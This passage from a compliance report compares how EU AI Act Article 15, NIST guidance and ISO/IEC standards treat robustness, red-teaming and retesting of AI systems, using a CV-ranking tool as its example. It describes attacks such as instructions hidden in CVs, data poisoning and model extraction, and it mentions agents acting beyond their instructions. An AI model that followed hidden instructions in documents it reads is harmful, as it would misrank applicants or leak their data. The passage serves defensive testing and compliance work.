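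This answer works best when each successful attack does limited harm and the limit on the success rate is loose enough to test. But if hidden text could make the CV tool send every stored application to a stranger, even a 1% success rate would be intolerable. Supporting a limit of 0.01% would take almost 30,000 independent attempts without a success. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare failures, no practical test is large enough and other evidence has to support the claim. Here the provider could remove the tool's ability to send files, which an engineer can verify from the code and access rights, whatever the hidden text contains.

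The objection also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of. Article 15(5) concerns attempts by outsiders, who can avoid the 300 attacks in the provider's file. A low average success rate is weak evidence that the system would withstand a determined attacker who tries many methods and keeps the one that works. The compliance case should therefore give the measured rate alongside the result of at least one adaptive campaign by a skilled tester. If that tester finds a method that succeeds half the time, the provider must fix the weakness, even if the average over all attacks remains low.

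### Accuracy, cost and independence

A stricter defence can harm honest applicants. Suppose a new detector flags 95% of CVs with hidden instructions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 10,000 applications, 100 of which contain an attack, it would flag 95 attackers and 198 honest applicants. Only 8% of attacks succeed against the unprotected tool, so moving every flagged CV to the bottom of the list would harm 198 honest applicants to prevent about eight successful attacks. Sending flagged CVs to a recruiter would be much fairer. The provider needs limits on both false alarms and successful attacks, and should test both in the same run.

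The conflict can also arise inside the model. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, improved accuracy but made some models more vulnerable to attack. The recruitment toolkit calls for providers to document how their cybersecurity measures affect the Act's other requirements.

Cost limits the kinds of claim a small company can support. A program can make several hundred attempts on the CV tool overnight, but human testers are far more expensive. If one human campaign cost €5,000, the 59 campaigns without a successful attack needed to show a success rate below 5% would cost €295,000, almost as much as the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 million. Such a company could more realistically use automated tests to estimate the rate and pay for one or two human campaigns to look for unknown weaknesses. It should not claim a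 success rate based on the human campaigns.

Owotogbe and colleagues call for testing by independent reviewers with enough access and no conflict of interest. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. At least three-quarters of the practitioners agreed with 41 of the 43, but nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

Providers pay outside testers, just as they pay notified bodies, so both have a commercial reason to be lenient. The provider can reduce this problem by agreeing the fee, the attacks and the pass limit beforehand, and by including the tester's full report in the technical documentation. If it cannot afford an outside test, it can pay for a few days' outside review of its test plan. The reviewer can judge whether the test is large and varied enough for the claim it has to support, which Kaur sees as the distinctive role of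 independent evaluators.

Independent testing is of limited use without access to the system's data and components. A tester with only an employer's account can upload CVs but cannot check the hiring records for poisoned data. In response to the practitioners' comments, Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, that an audit should identify the external models, data and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. For the CV tool, the report would have to state that nobody outside the supplier had inspected the language model's training data, so the claim about model poisoning depends on the supplier's assurances and on a search that could have missed a trigger.

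## What NIST expects of performance and security evaluation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its guidance on AI is voluntary, and it does not license or inspect AI products or fine their makers. A company that sells its CV tool in the United States may already have done extensive testing based on that guidance. Before entering the EU market, it will want to know how much of this testing it can use for Article 15.

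### How voluntary guidance gains force

Government purchasing can make NIST guidance a requirement for suppliers. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, notes that federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework for information systems, which calls for security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. (This framework is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023.) A supplier may therefore have to implement those controls to win a federal contract. Private customers can also write NIST documents into their contracts. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use one of NIST's voluntary drafts on AI security as a benchmark for whether a company has been diligent.

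Following NIST's guidance also has some legal value under state law in Texas. The state's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing. The same protection is available if an internal review finds the violation and the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. EU law offers no such protection for following NIST's guidance.

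NIST's latest documents use the term "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones use "AI". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US federal government has adopted the new term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. OCC (2026), a framework for US bank examiners, applies the term to everyday uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, not only to systems that outperform people. The CV tool would be an SI system in this sense.

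### What the Measure function asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's context and risks, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about the results. Each function contains numbered outcomes, and organisations may adopt all of them or only some.

Under Measure, organisations should test a system before deployment and regularly during operation, and report results with "associated measures of uncertainty". The table shows the outcomes that matter most for testing, with examples for the CV tool.

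| Outcome | What NIST asks for | Possible record for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Choice of metrics | Metrics for the most significant risks first, and a record of risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured" | Attack success rate for hidden text, and a note that no search can rule out a trigger in the supplier's model |
| 1.3 Independent review | Regular assessments involving independent assessors or "experts who did not serve as front-line developers" | The reviewer's name, role and comments |
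| 2.1 Test materials | Documentation of test sets, metrics and tools | The 500 altered CVs and the script that scores them |
| 2.3 Performance | Measurements in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Results on real file formats and typical numbers of applicants |
| 2.4 Monitoring in use | Monitoring of the system and its components in production | How often the filter removes text each week |
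| 2.5 Validity and reliability | Evidence that the system is "valid and reliable", and documented limits on how far the results generalise | Agreement with recruiters, and a list of professions the test did not include |
| 2.6 Safety | Regular evaluation, and evidence that the system can "fail safely" | What happens when the tool cannot read a file |
| 2.7 Security and resilience | Security and resilience "evaluated and documented" | Reports on hidden text, false hiring records and data leaks |

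None of these outcomes sets a pass mark. Measure 2.6 comes closest, because it requires evidence that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. Suppose two companies sell identical CV tools and measure an attack success rate of 3%. If one tolerates 5% and the other 1%, only the first can release its tool, although applicants face the same risk from both.

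Like NIST, the AI Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider, but Article 9(8) requires the provider to define its metrics and thresholds before testing. The Act also lets authorities reject the provider's choice. NIST asks organisations to document their risk tolerance, but has no authority to reject it.

NIST is stricter about independent review than the Act's internal-control procedure, which lets the engineer who ran an attack also review the report. Measure 1.3 calls for at least one reviewer who did not build the system. In a company of ten people, this could be a developer from another product or an outside consultant. Following NIST here gives a provider more credible evidence at fairly low cost.

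Measure 2.7 is very short but covers problems ranging from stolen models to hidden text. The explanatory text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns. It describes resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, which includes accidents. An American report on "security and resilience" may therefore mix attacks with ordinary faults. The provider should separate the two for the EU file, because a test with badly scanned CVs supports a claim about robustness but not one about cybersecurity.

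### Retesting after a change

The Framework has no outcome devoted to regression testing. Under Measure 4.3, organisations should document "measurable performance improvements or declines" using consultation and data from actual use, so they would find many problems only after release. Manage 4.1 includes change management in the post-deployment monitoring plan, and Manage 3.2 covers monitoring of pre-trained models. A provider could satisfy all three without running the old and new versions on the same CVs.

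NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which supplements the Framework with suggested actions, is more specific. For Measure 2.7, it recommends red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction, among other attacks. It also recommends verifying that fine-tuning has not weakened a model's safety and security controls. It does not specify how many attempts to make or how much loss is acceptable.

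SP 800-53 has clearer rules on changes, although it was written for information systems in general. Its controls include analysing the security impact of a change before making it, checking afterwards that the affected controls still work, and testing security patches for side effects before installing them. A separate control covers penetration testing. If an engineer loosens the filter to keep text for screen readers, these controls would naturally prompt a repeat of the hidden-text attack. They may not reveal negative flips in the rankings, because they are designed to ensure security rather than consistent answers.

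### A common vocabulary for attacks

Measure 2.7 leaves the organisation to decide which attacks to test. The best place in NIST's guidance to find candidates is AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

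There are four goals:

- **Availability breakdown** makes the system slow, unusable or generally inaccurate.
- **Integrity violation** makes it produce a wrong output that suits the attacker.
- **Privacy compromise** reveals information about the training data or the model.
- **Misuse enablement** gets around restrictions on what a generative system may be used for.

Capabilities are what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model, its inputs or the outside material it reads. Some attackers can only send queries. The attacker's knowledge of the model may be full (white-box), partial (grey-box), or little or none (black-box).

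An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, for example, commits an integrity violation at the deployment stage. The applicant controls a document that the model reads and usually has black-box knowledge of the model. Someone who plants false hiring records may have the same goal but attacks during training, so the provider needs different tests and defences. A test report that states the attacker's goal, the stage of the attack, and what the attacker controls and knows gives the reader most of a threat model, but not the attacker's budget.

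The taxonomy covers four of the five targets in Article 15(5) well:

| Article 15(5) | Closest classes in NIST's taxonomy | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoning of training data, including targeted and backdoor poisoning | Close match |
| Model poisoning | Model poisoning and supply-chain attacks | NIST also includes direct changes to a model, while the Act refers to pre-trained components used in training |
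| Adversarial examples | Evasion, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection | NIST treats prompt injection separately from evasion, while the Act does not mention it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference, model extraction and the extraction of hidden prompts | NIST names the individual attacks, while the Act gives only the general term |
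| Model flaws | None | A flaw is a weakness, whereas the taxonomy classifies attacks |

Property inference is easy to overlook because it reveals facts about the training data as a whole rather than about one person. A competitor might use the CV tool's scores to estimate what share of the successful candidates in the hiring records were women. The result could damage the employer even though no individual CV would leak.

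Some NIST classes have no direct counterpart among the Act's five targets. In an availability attack, for example, an applicant could upload a file that keeps the language model busy for several minutes and delays everyone else's ranking. The first sentence of Article 15(5) covers this because it includes attempts to alter a system's performance. It also covers misuse enablement by an unauthorised outsider, which alters the system's use. A provider could miss both attacks by testing only the Act's five targets, or miss model flaws by testing only NIST's classes.

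### The taxonomy's view of defences

Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have used stronger attacks to break many published defences against evasion. They consider three approaches more durable: training on adversarial examples, randomised smoothing, and formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically. All three require extra computing power and usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Most machine-learning tasks also have no equivalent of the security proofs used in cryptography, so researchers still design defences by trial and error.

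NIST's advice on prompt injection is especially useful for the CV tool. Because current defences do not stop every injection technique, NIST suggests that designers assume an injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material. The provider could therefore deny the model that reads CVs access to email, other applicants' files and the database of final decisions.

A provider can cite this advice to show that perfect resistance is not the state of the art. But the advice would be a weak justification for omitting the recommended restrictions, because the same document describes the risk and a way to limit it.

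NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and defences against them, and includes a new index of those attacks. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, so providers should still treat the 2025 edition as final. An index makes it easier to state each attack's exact class in a test report, but the report should also name the edition, since a later one may reorganise the classes.

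### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

NIST is also extending its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing cyber risk, to AI through the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published the preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. According to NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST was still reviewing those comments in November 2026, after three online working sessions in April and May.

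NIST divides the draft into three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The first bears most directly on Article 15. The third matters too, because applicants can use chatbots to find wording that beats the CV tool.

The underlying Cybersecurity Framework has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Four of them come close to the Act's "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for". A provider that has organised its evidence by these functions will have covered most of the five actions, but must still connect them to the five targets. The framework also calls for assessing the risk of changes and learning from security tests and exercises. These provisions support retesting and drills, but the framework gives no method for comparing versions.

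The Profile's perspective is less suitable because NIST describes the three areas as sources of risk that affect "an organization's operational risk". The provider has to add harm to applicants before it ranks its risks, as with the similar definition in prEN 18282.

The control overlays are more concrete. Each one selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set for AI, which it calls COSAiS. NIST plans separate overlays for uses such as fine-tuning a predictive model, adapting generative AI and running AI agents. The CV tool could fall under more than one, since it is built on a language model but produces scores. In May 2026, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online guide from ai-era.pages.dev, listed the overlays for generative and agentic AI as unscheduled but expected in the second half of the year.

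A provider does not have to wait for the overlays, because SP 800-53 already contains the controls on testing and change, and the attack taxonomy describes the AI-specific attacks. The overlays could save work by showing which controls belong together, and they would give federal buyers a ready-made list of controls to put in contracts.

### Benchmarks and statistical uncertainty

AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to design and report tests that a computer can run and score. NIST issued it as an initial public draft and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge.

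These aims suit the stored attacks in the CV tool's regression suite, which another engineer should be able to rerun from the report alone. But an automated benchmark is usually fixed, so it does not replace an adaptive attack.

Commenters pointed to other gaps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because two agents can have the same average score while one solves the same tasks every time and the other succeeds on different tasks in each run. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations for certification, noting that regulators and insurers increasingly rely on results. This gap directly affects EU providers, because a benchmark can be perfectly reproducible and still not show whether a score is good enough for a system that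 ranks job applicants.

AI 800-3, published in early 2026, covers uncertainty in more depth. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Executive Gov, a US trade publication, notes that the two can differ and need different calculations.

The distinction also applies to attacks. Suppose the provider writes 100 hidden instructions and runs each ten times. Ten instructions succeed in every run and the other 90 never do. The attack success rate on these 100 instructions is exactly 10%, and more runs would not change it. But the provider has only 100 independent cases from which to estimate the rate for similar instructions, so the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 18%. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 8% to 12%.

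NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models for such estimates. These models separate the ability of the system from the difficulty of each test item. For attacks on the CV tool, a simple version would be:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w + s

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, w is the weakness of the tool and s is the strength of the attack. If w is −4, an average attack with s = 0 succeeds 1.8% of the time, and a strong one with s = 2 succeeds 11.9% of the time. If the provider replaces average attacks in its suite with strong ones, the measured success rate can rise more than sixfold even though the tool has not changed. If the provider runs some of the same attacks on both versions of the tool, it can estimate w and s separately and tell whether a higher success rate comes from a weaker tool or from stronger attacks.

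NIST demonstrated the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST says it can also show how much each source contributes to the variation in results and which questions are hardest.

Those were tests of knowledge and reasoning, where models get many answers right and many wrong. The CV tool's provider hopes for almost no successful attacks, and three successes in 300 attempts are too few to estimate the strength of each attack reliably. The method also depends on choosing the right statistical model. AI 800-3 is therefore most useful to the provider for measuring accuracy, or for attack tests in which a fair number of attempts succeed.

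### Testing programmes and guidance on agents

NIST uses the abbreviation TEVV for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In 2025 it published an outline for a TEVV "zero draft", a first text that private standards organisations can develop further. A standard based on it would give companies a common process for planning and documenting tests. The outline sets no requirements for the CV tool.

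NIST also tests models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes AITE, a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. Testing on unseen data serves the same purpose as withholding some of the stored attacks from the CV tool's developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose hijacking tests showed how much a tailored attack can raise the success rate, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Early in 2026 it asked the public for information on AI agent security. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the center's November draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. A provider could apply the same idea to attackers by comparing how often testers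 with and without a chatbot get hidden text past the filter.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices, including verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant action that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, which excludes hijacked agents. The practices therefore help more with agents that exceed their instructions than with the attacks in Article 15(5).

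Guidance on responding to attacks is less developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report, IR 8621, on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. If a supplier's update lets hidden text through, the CV tool's provider needs to know who is responsible for what. Until NIST clarifies this, the contract should state who investigates, who keeps the evidence and who can restore the old model.

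### The revised Framework

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to the 2023 Framework, for public comment. The draft's graphic still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Until NIST adopts a final version, a provider should cite version 1.0 and record the version number, because the wording or position of outcomes such as Measure 2.7 could change.

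In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to revise the Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text includes an outcome on fairness and bias, Measure 2.11. Whether or not the final revision keeps it, the CV tool's provider will still need to test for fairness and bias in the EU, because the Act requires it to manage risks to fundamental rights and discrimination law applies to hiring.

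### Using a NIST file for Article 15

Suppose an American company wants to sell its CV tool in the EU from December 2027. Its NIST file contains a Measure 2.7 report on 300 hidden-text attacks, six of which succeeded. In a memo, the company describes the remaining risk as "moderate" and gives its insurance as the reason for accepting it. The file also includes the test CVs, comments from an independent reviewer and a year of monitoring data.

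The documentation NIST expects of test sets, metrics and tools covers much of what Annex IV requires about testing. The monitoring data can support the plan under Article 72, and the documented limits on the results can help with the instructions for use. If the company chose its attacks from NIST's taxonomy, it can also show that it chose them systematically. The taxonomy is good evidence of the state of the art that Article 8 refers to.

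The memo is the weakest document in the file. Under Manage 1.3, a company can respond to a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Insurance transfers the company's financial loss, but it does not help an applicant who loses an interview. Article 9(5) of the Act requires the company to explain why it could not reduce the success rate further through design and development.

The company must also set a threshold before testing. If it now chooses 1%, the old result of 2% is a reason to improve the filter, and it must run a new test on the version it will sell in the EU.

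The file may also have nothing on data poisoning or confidentiality attacks, because the Framework lets organisations choose which outcomes to pursue. The company has to address each of the Act's five targets and decide which of the five actions are appropriate. It also needs regression tests with limits for accuracy and security, and a plan for model updates that forms part of the first conformity assessment.

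EU law also requires steps for which NIST has no equivalent: signed and dated test reports, the EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking, registration in the EU database, and ten years of record keeping. Even a complete NIST file gives no presumption of conformity, because NIST's documents are not harmonised standards.

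## What ISO and IEC standards expect, and how the three regimes compare

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish joint technical standards that companies use worldwide. Their subcommittee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

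Management-system standards set requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, while test standards explain how to measure a model or system. The maker of the CV tool could earn a certificate under a management-system standard without using any test standards.

### ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems

The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI. It requires the organisation to set a policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, and then check and improve its own work.

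Clause 9, on performance evaluation, has three parts:

- **Monitoring and measurement.** The organisation decides what to measure, how to get valid results and how often to do it, and keeps the results as evidence, as Cyberday's *Monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation* summarises the clause.
- **Internal audit.** Impartial auditors check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, according to the outline in myctrl.tools' *Performance Evaluation*.
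- **Management review.** Senior managers look at the results, at what has changed and at whether staff completed earlier actions.

In 42001, "performance" covers the results of the management system as well as those of the AI, and the clause lets the company choose what to measure. The maker of the CV tool could track the attack success rate every quarter, but it could also track complaints from employers and the share of staff who have finished their training.

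Annex A contains 38 controls, according to BSI's *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026). Control A.6.2.4 covers verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). According to Cyberday's *AI system verification and validation*, the organisation must document its procedures for both and specify when and how to apply them. For the CV tool, verification could show that the filter removes white text as designed, and validation could show that the ranking helps recruiters find suitable people.

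Control A.6.2.6 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers operation and monitoring after release. BSI, which sells certification, matches this control and clause 9 to the AI Act's post-market monitoring rules in Article 72. A company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 management system should already have much of the data it needs for its Article 72 plan.

Annex B gives guidance on each control. The guidance on verification and validation applies to every kind of AI system and is brief, probably less than a page judging by the contents list of ISO/IEC's final draft of the standard (2023).

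An organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it records its reasons in a "statement of applicability". An employer that only uses the CV tool might have good reasons to omit some development controls, but the tool's maker would struggle to justify omitting verification and validation.

### What a 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum number of test attacks, so two companies that sell CV tools could both pass the audit with very different testing. One might attack its tool 3,000 times before every release and block the release if more than 1% of the attacks succeed. The other might make 20 attempts and tolerate a success rate of 10%. Both could be certified if they have written down their procedures, followed them and kept the results, though the auditor may well question the 20 attempts.

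A certificate therefore shows that the company has a management system and follows it. An employer still has to read the test report to find out whether hidden text can move a candidate up the list.

The certificate's scope and timing further weaken its link to a particular system. Under clause 4.3, the organisation sets the boundaries of its management system, so the certificate might not cover every product it sells. Management-system certificates usually run for three years, with surveillance audits in between. The CV tool's supplier could replace the language model several times in that time.

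In 2025, ISO and IEC published a companion standard, 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The public enquiry on adopting it in Europe (CEN, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006*, 2026) closed on 10 October 2026. Better-qualified auditors may ask harder questions about a test plan, but they will still be auditing the organisation and will not run adversarial tests on its product.

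The certificate has some value as supporting evidence. A company that has passed an outside audit is more likely to have complete, dated test reports and a named person who acts on them. An authority could reasonably trust those records a little more, while judging the tests on their merits.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), helps organisations fit AI risks into their existing risk management. It contains guidance rather than requirements, and it is too general to help the CV tool's provider choose which attacks to try.

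### Measuring accuracy and naming qualities

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) covers models that sort items into classes, such as "interview" and "reject". A single accuracy figure can mislead for these models. If 100 of 1,000 applicants deserve an interview, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate but selects none of the 100.

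Testers therefore also report precision, the share of selected applicants who deserved selection, and recall, the share of deserving applicants whom the tool selected. If 100 applicants deserve selection and the tool selects 120 people, 80 of whom deserve it, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%.

TS 4213 also lists conditions for a fair measurement. The test data should be representative, and testers should limit information leakage and "channel effects". Leakage happens if the same CV appears in both the training and the test data. A channel effect can occur if all the successful candidates in the data applied through one website, because the model may have learned to recognise that website's page layout.

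These checks give the provider a reliable figure for ordinary accuracy, which it needs to measure how much an attack lowers accuracy. On their own, they provide no evidence about attacks. The scope is also narrow for a tool that ranks people instead of sorting them into classes. The planned replacement, ISO/IEC (2026), adds regression, clustering and recommendation. "Regression" here means predicting a number, such as a salary, and is unrelated to regression testing. ISO registered the draft on 29 May 2026, and the German standards body DIN lists an edition of the ISO/IEC draft (2026) dated July.

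ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities a good AI system should have. It adds six characteristics to a general model of software quality. It also redefines "functional correctness" because, as arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* explains, machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. The 2023 edition is still in force, but ISO/IEC's catalogue shows a second edition in its enquiry phase. The draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, includes characteristics such as robustness, transparency and "intervenability" (whether an operator can step in to prevent harm).

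The provider can use such a list to look for gaps in its tests. For example, the provider may have 20 tests of the ranking's accuracy but none of whether a recruiter can stop a faulty ranking before rejection emails go out. But the quality model does not specify how much robustness is enough.

### The 24029 series on neural networks

ISO and IEC define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". This definition is broader than the AI Act's because it includes attacks, so the provider again has to separate attacks from faults in its EU file.

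Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview. It sorts test methods into three families by the kind of question they answer:

- **Statistical methods** measure how often something happens on a set of data, such as the share of scanned CVs that the tool misreads.
- **Formal methods** try to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range.
- **Empirical methods** rely on trials, observation and expert judgement, for example by letting a few recruiters use the tool for a month.

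Testers usually combine them, because each family covers only part of robustness.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains formal methods. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement precisely and runs a program that tries to prove the network meets it. The program may find a proof, a counterexample or neither.

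Part 2 gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". A local property might be that the label stays the same when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof covers every angle in that range, including angles no tester would try, but only for that photograph. A global property covers all possible inputs and is much harder to specify, except where each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

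Formal methods also scale poorly to large networks. The maker of the CV tool is unlikely to prove anything useful about a language model with billions of parameters. It has a better chance with the filter, which is ordinary code. A proof that the filter removes all text below a certain size would be strong evidence that the tool is protected against that one trick.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2025) describes two tests that would suit the CV tool. In the first, the tester measures accuracy under normal and difficult conditions and calculates the drop. If the tool agrees with recruiters on 90% of ordinary CVs and 86% of scanned ones, the drop is four percentage points. In the second, the tester makes a specific change to each input, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and counts how often the output changes when it shouldn't. This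 test doesn't need recruiters to judge every CV.

The draft requires testers to examine disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A tool might handle scanned pages and two-column layouts separately but fail on a scanned two-column page.

It names adversarial testing as one way to measure a drop in performance. It suggests measuring the share of inputs that a model misclassifies when an attacker can change each one by up to a fixed amount. The provider of the CV tool would have to adapt this method because text has no comparable limit.

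The organisation must set its threshold before the test and justify it, much as Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires. The draft gives no figures. Its pass rule is also rather crude, because a system passes if the measured rate is below the threshold, with no allowance for chance. A careful provider would apply the threshold to the upper end of the confidence interval instead.

### The 42119 series on testing and red-teaming

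The 42119 series applies ISO's general software-testing standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) provides the overview. Testers begin by listing what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and choose tests for the most important ones. They must follow the 29119 test processes and document their work in the prescribed format. A provider that does this will have much of the testing documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires.

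Part 2 adds two levels of testing to the usual ones for software: data quality testing, which examines the data behind the model, and model testing, which examines the model by itself. Both normally come before integration testing, which checks whether the components work together. Integration testing is therefore the first level likely to reveal the white-text attack.

Other parts of the series are still in development:

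- **Part 3** gives guidance on verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. Its final text, ISO/IEC (2026), reached the approval stage in February.
- **Part 7** concerns red-teaming. ISO/IEC (2025) describes its planned contents: terms, risks and attack routes, methods for planning and running an assessment, reporting, and how to fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle.
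- **Part 8**, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, covers generative systems that take text prompts and produce text. It includes red-teaming among its methods and builds on Part 7.

Part 7 could help employers compare CV tools more fairly if it leads testers to report their attacks in the same way. But it will be guidance, so a company could follow it loosely and still mention it in its sales material.

### ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI systems

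The newest of these standards, ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026), came out on 14 October 2026 and deals with security threats specific to AI. According to an outline by the security consultancy IsecT (*ISO/IEC 27090*, 2026), it covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each threat gets about a page on how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect.

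This is the most useful of the ISO and IEC standards for Article 15(5). It covers the attacks that the Act names, adds prompt injection, and can serve as evidence of the state of the art. The maker of the CV tool could record a test for each threat in the standard, or a reason for having none.

It is less helpful for model flaws because, according to IsecT, it largely disregards design faults, bugs and accidents. It also pays little attention to insiders, such as an employee who edits the hiring records. Its page of advice per threat cannot replace a test plan, so the provider still has to choose the number of attempts and the limit.

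### Where regression testing appears

The 29119 series defines regression testing as testing after a change to find failures in the parts that did not change. This definition suits conventional software better than a retrained model, which has no unchanged part to test.

The AI standards deal with retesting in several places:

| Standard | Latest known status in December 2026 | Bearing on retesting |
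|---|---|---|
| 42001, management systems | Published in December 2023 | The organisation decides when to repeat verification and validation |
| TS 4213, classification performance | Published in 2022, with a replacement in draft | "Regression" in the new title is a statistical task |
| 24029-1 and 24029-2, overview and formal methods | Published in 2021 and 2023 | Part 2 includes changes in robustness during operation |
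| 24029-3, statistical methods | Draft, voting closed in April 2026 | Repeated tests during operation and at re-evaluation |
| 25059, quality characteristics | Published in 2023, with a second edition in draft | Defines qualities, not test schedules |
| 42119-2, overview of AI testing | Published in November 2025 | "Periodic repetition of initial model tests" |
| 42119-3, verification and validation | Final text, awaiting approval | Covers the whole life cycle |
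| 42119-7 and 42119-8, red-teaming and generative AI | In development | Part 7 is to fit red-teaming into the life cycle |
| 27090, security threats | Published in October 2026 | Maps threats to life-cycle stages |

Voting on the draft of 24029-3 closed on 28 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The draft's rules on retesting are specific enough for the CV tool's provider to use now. If the provider moves the model to cheaper hardware that stores numbers less precisely, it should check that the tool still meets its thresholds. During operation, the provider must regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds as before release, more often where the risk is higher. NIST suggests a related check, which is to compare new data statistically with the original test conditions, according to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*.

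For a system that keeps learning, the draft requires tests on both new and old data. These tests can show whether a tool has adapted to this year's applicants but become worse at judging applicants like last year's. A later re-evaluation must repeat the original verification and validation.

All of these tests compare a result with a threshold. The draft does not require the provider to compare the old and new versions case by case, so the provider should add its own search for negative flips.

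### Why the Commission asked for European standards

ISO and IEC published 42001 before the AI Act became law, and the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that 42001 did not fully match the Act's final text, as Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN adopted 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, which may confuse buyers who see "EN" on a certificate. A month earlier, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) had explained that 42001 is "not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act", whereas EN 18286, on quality management, is intended to be.

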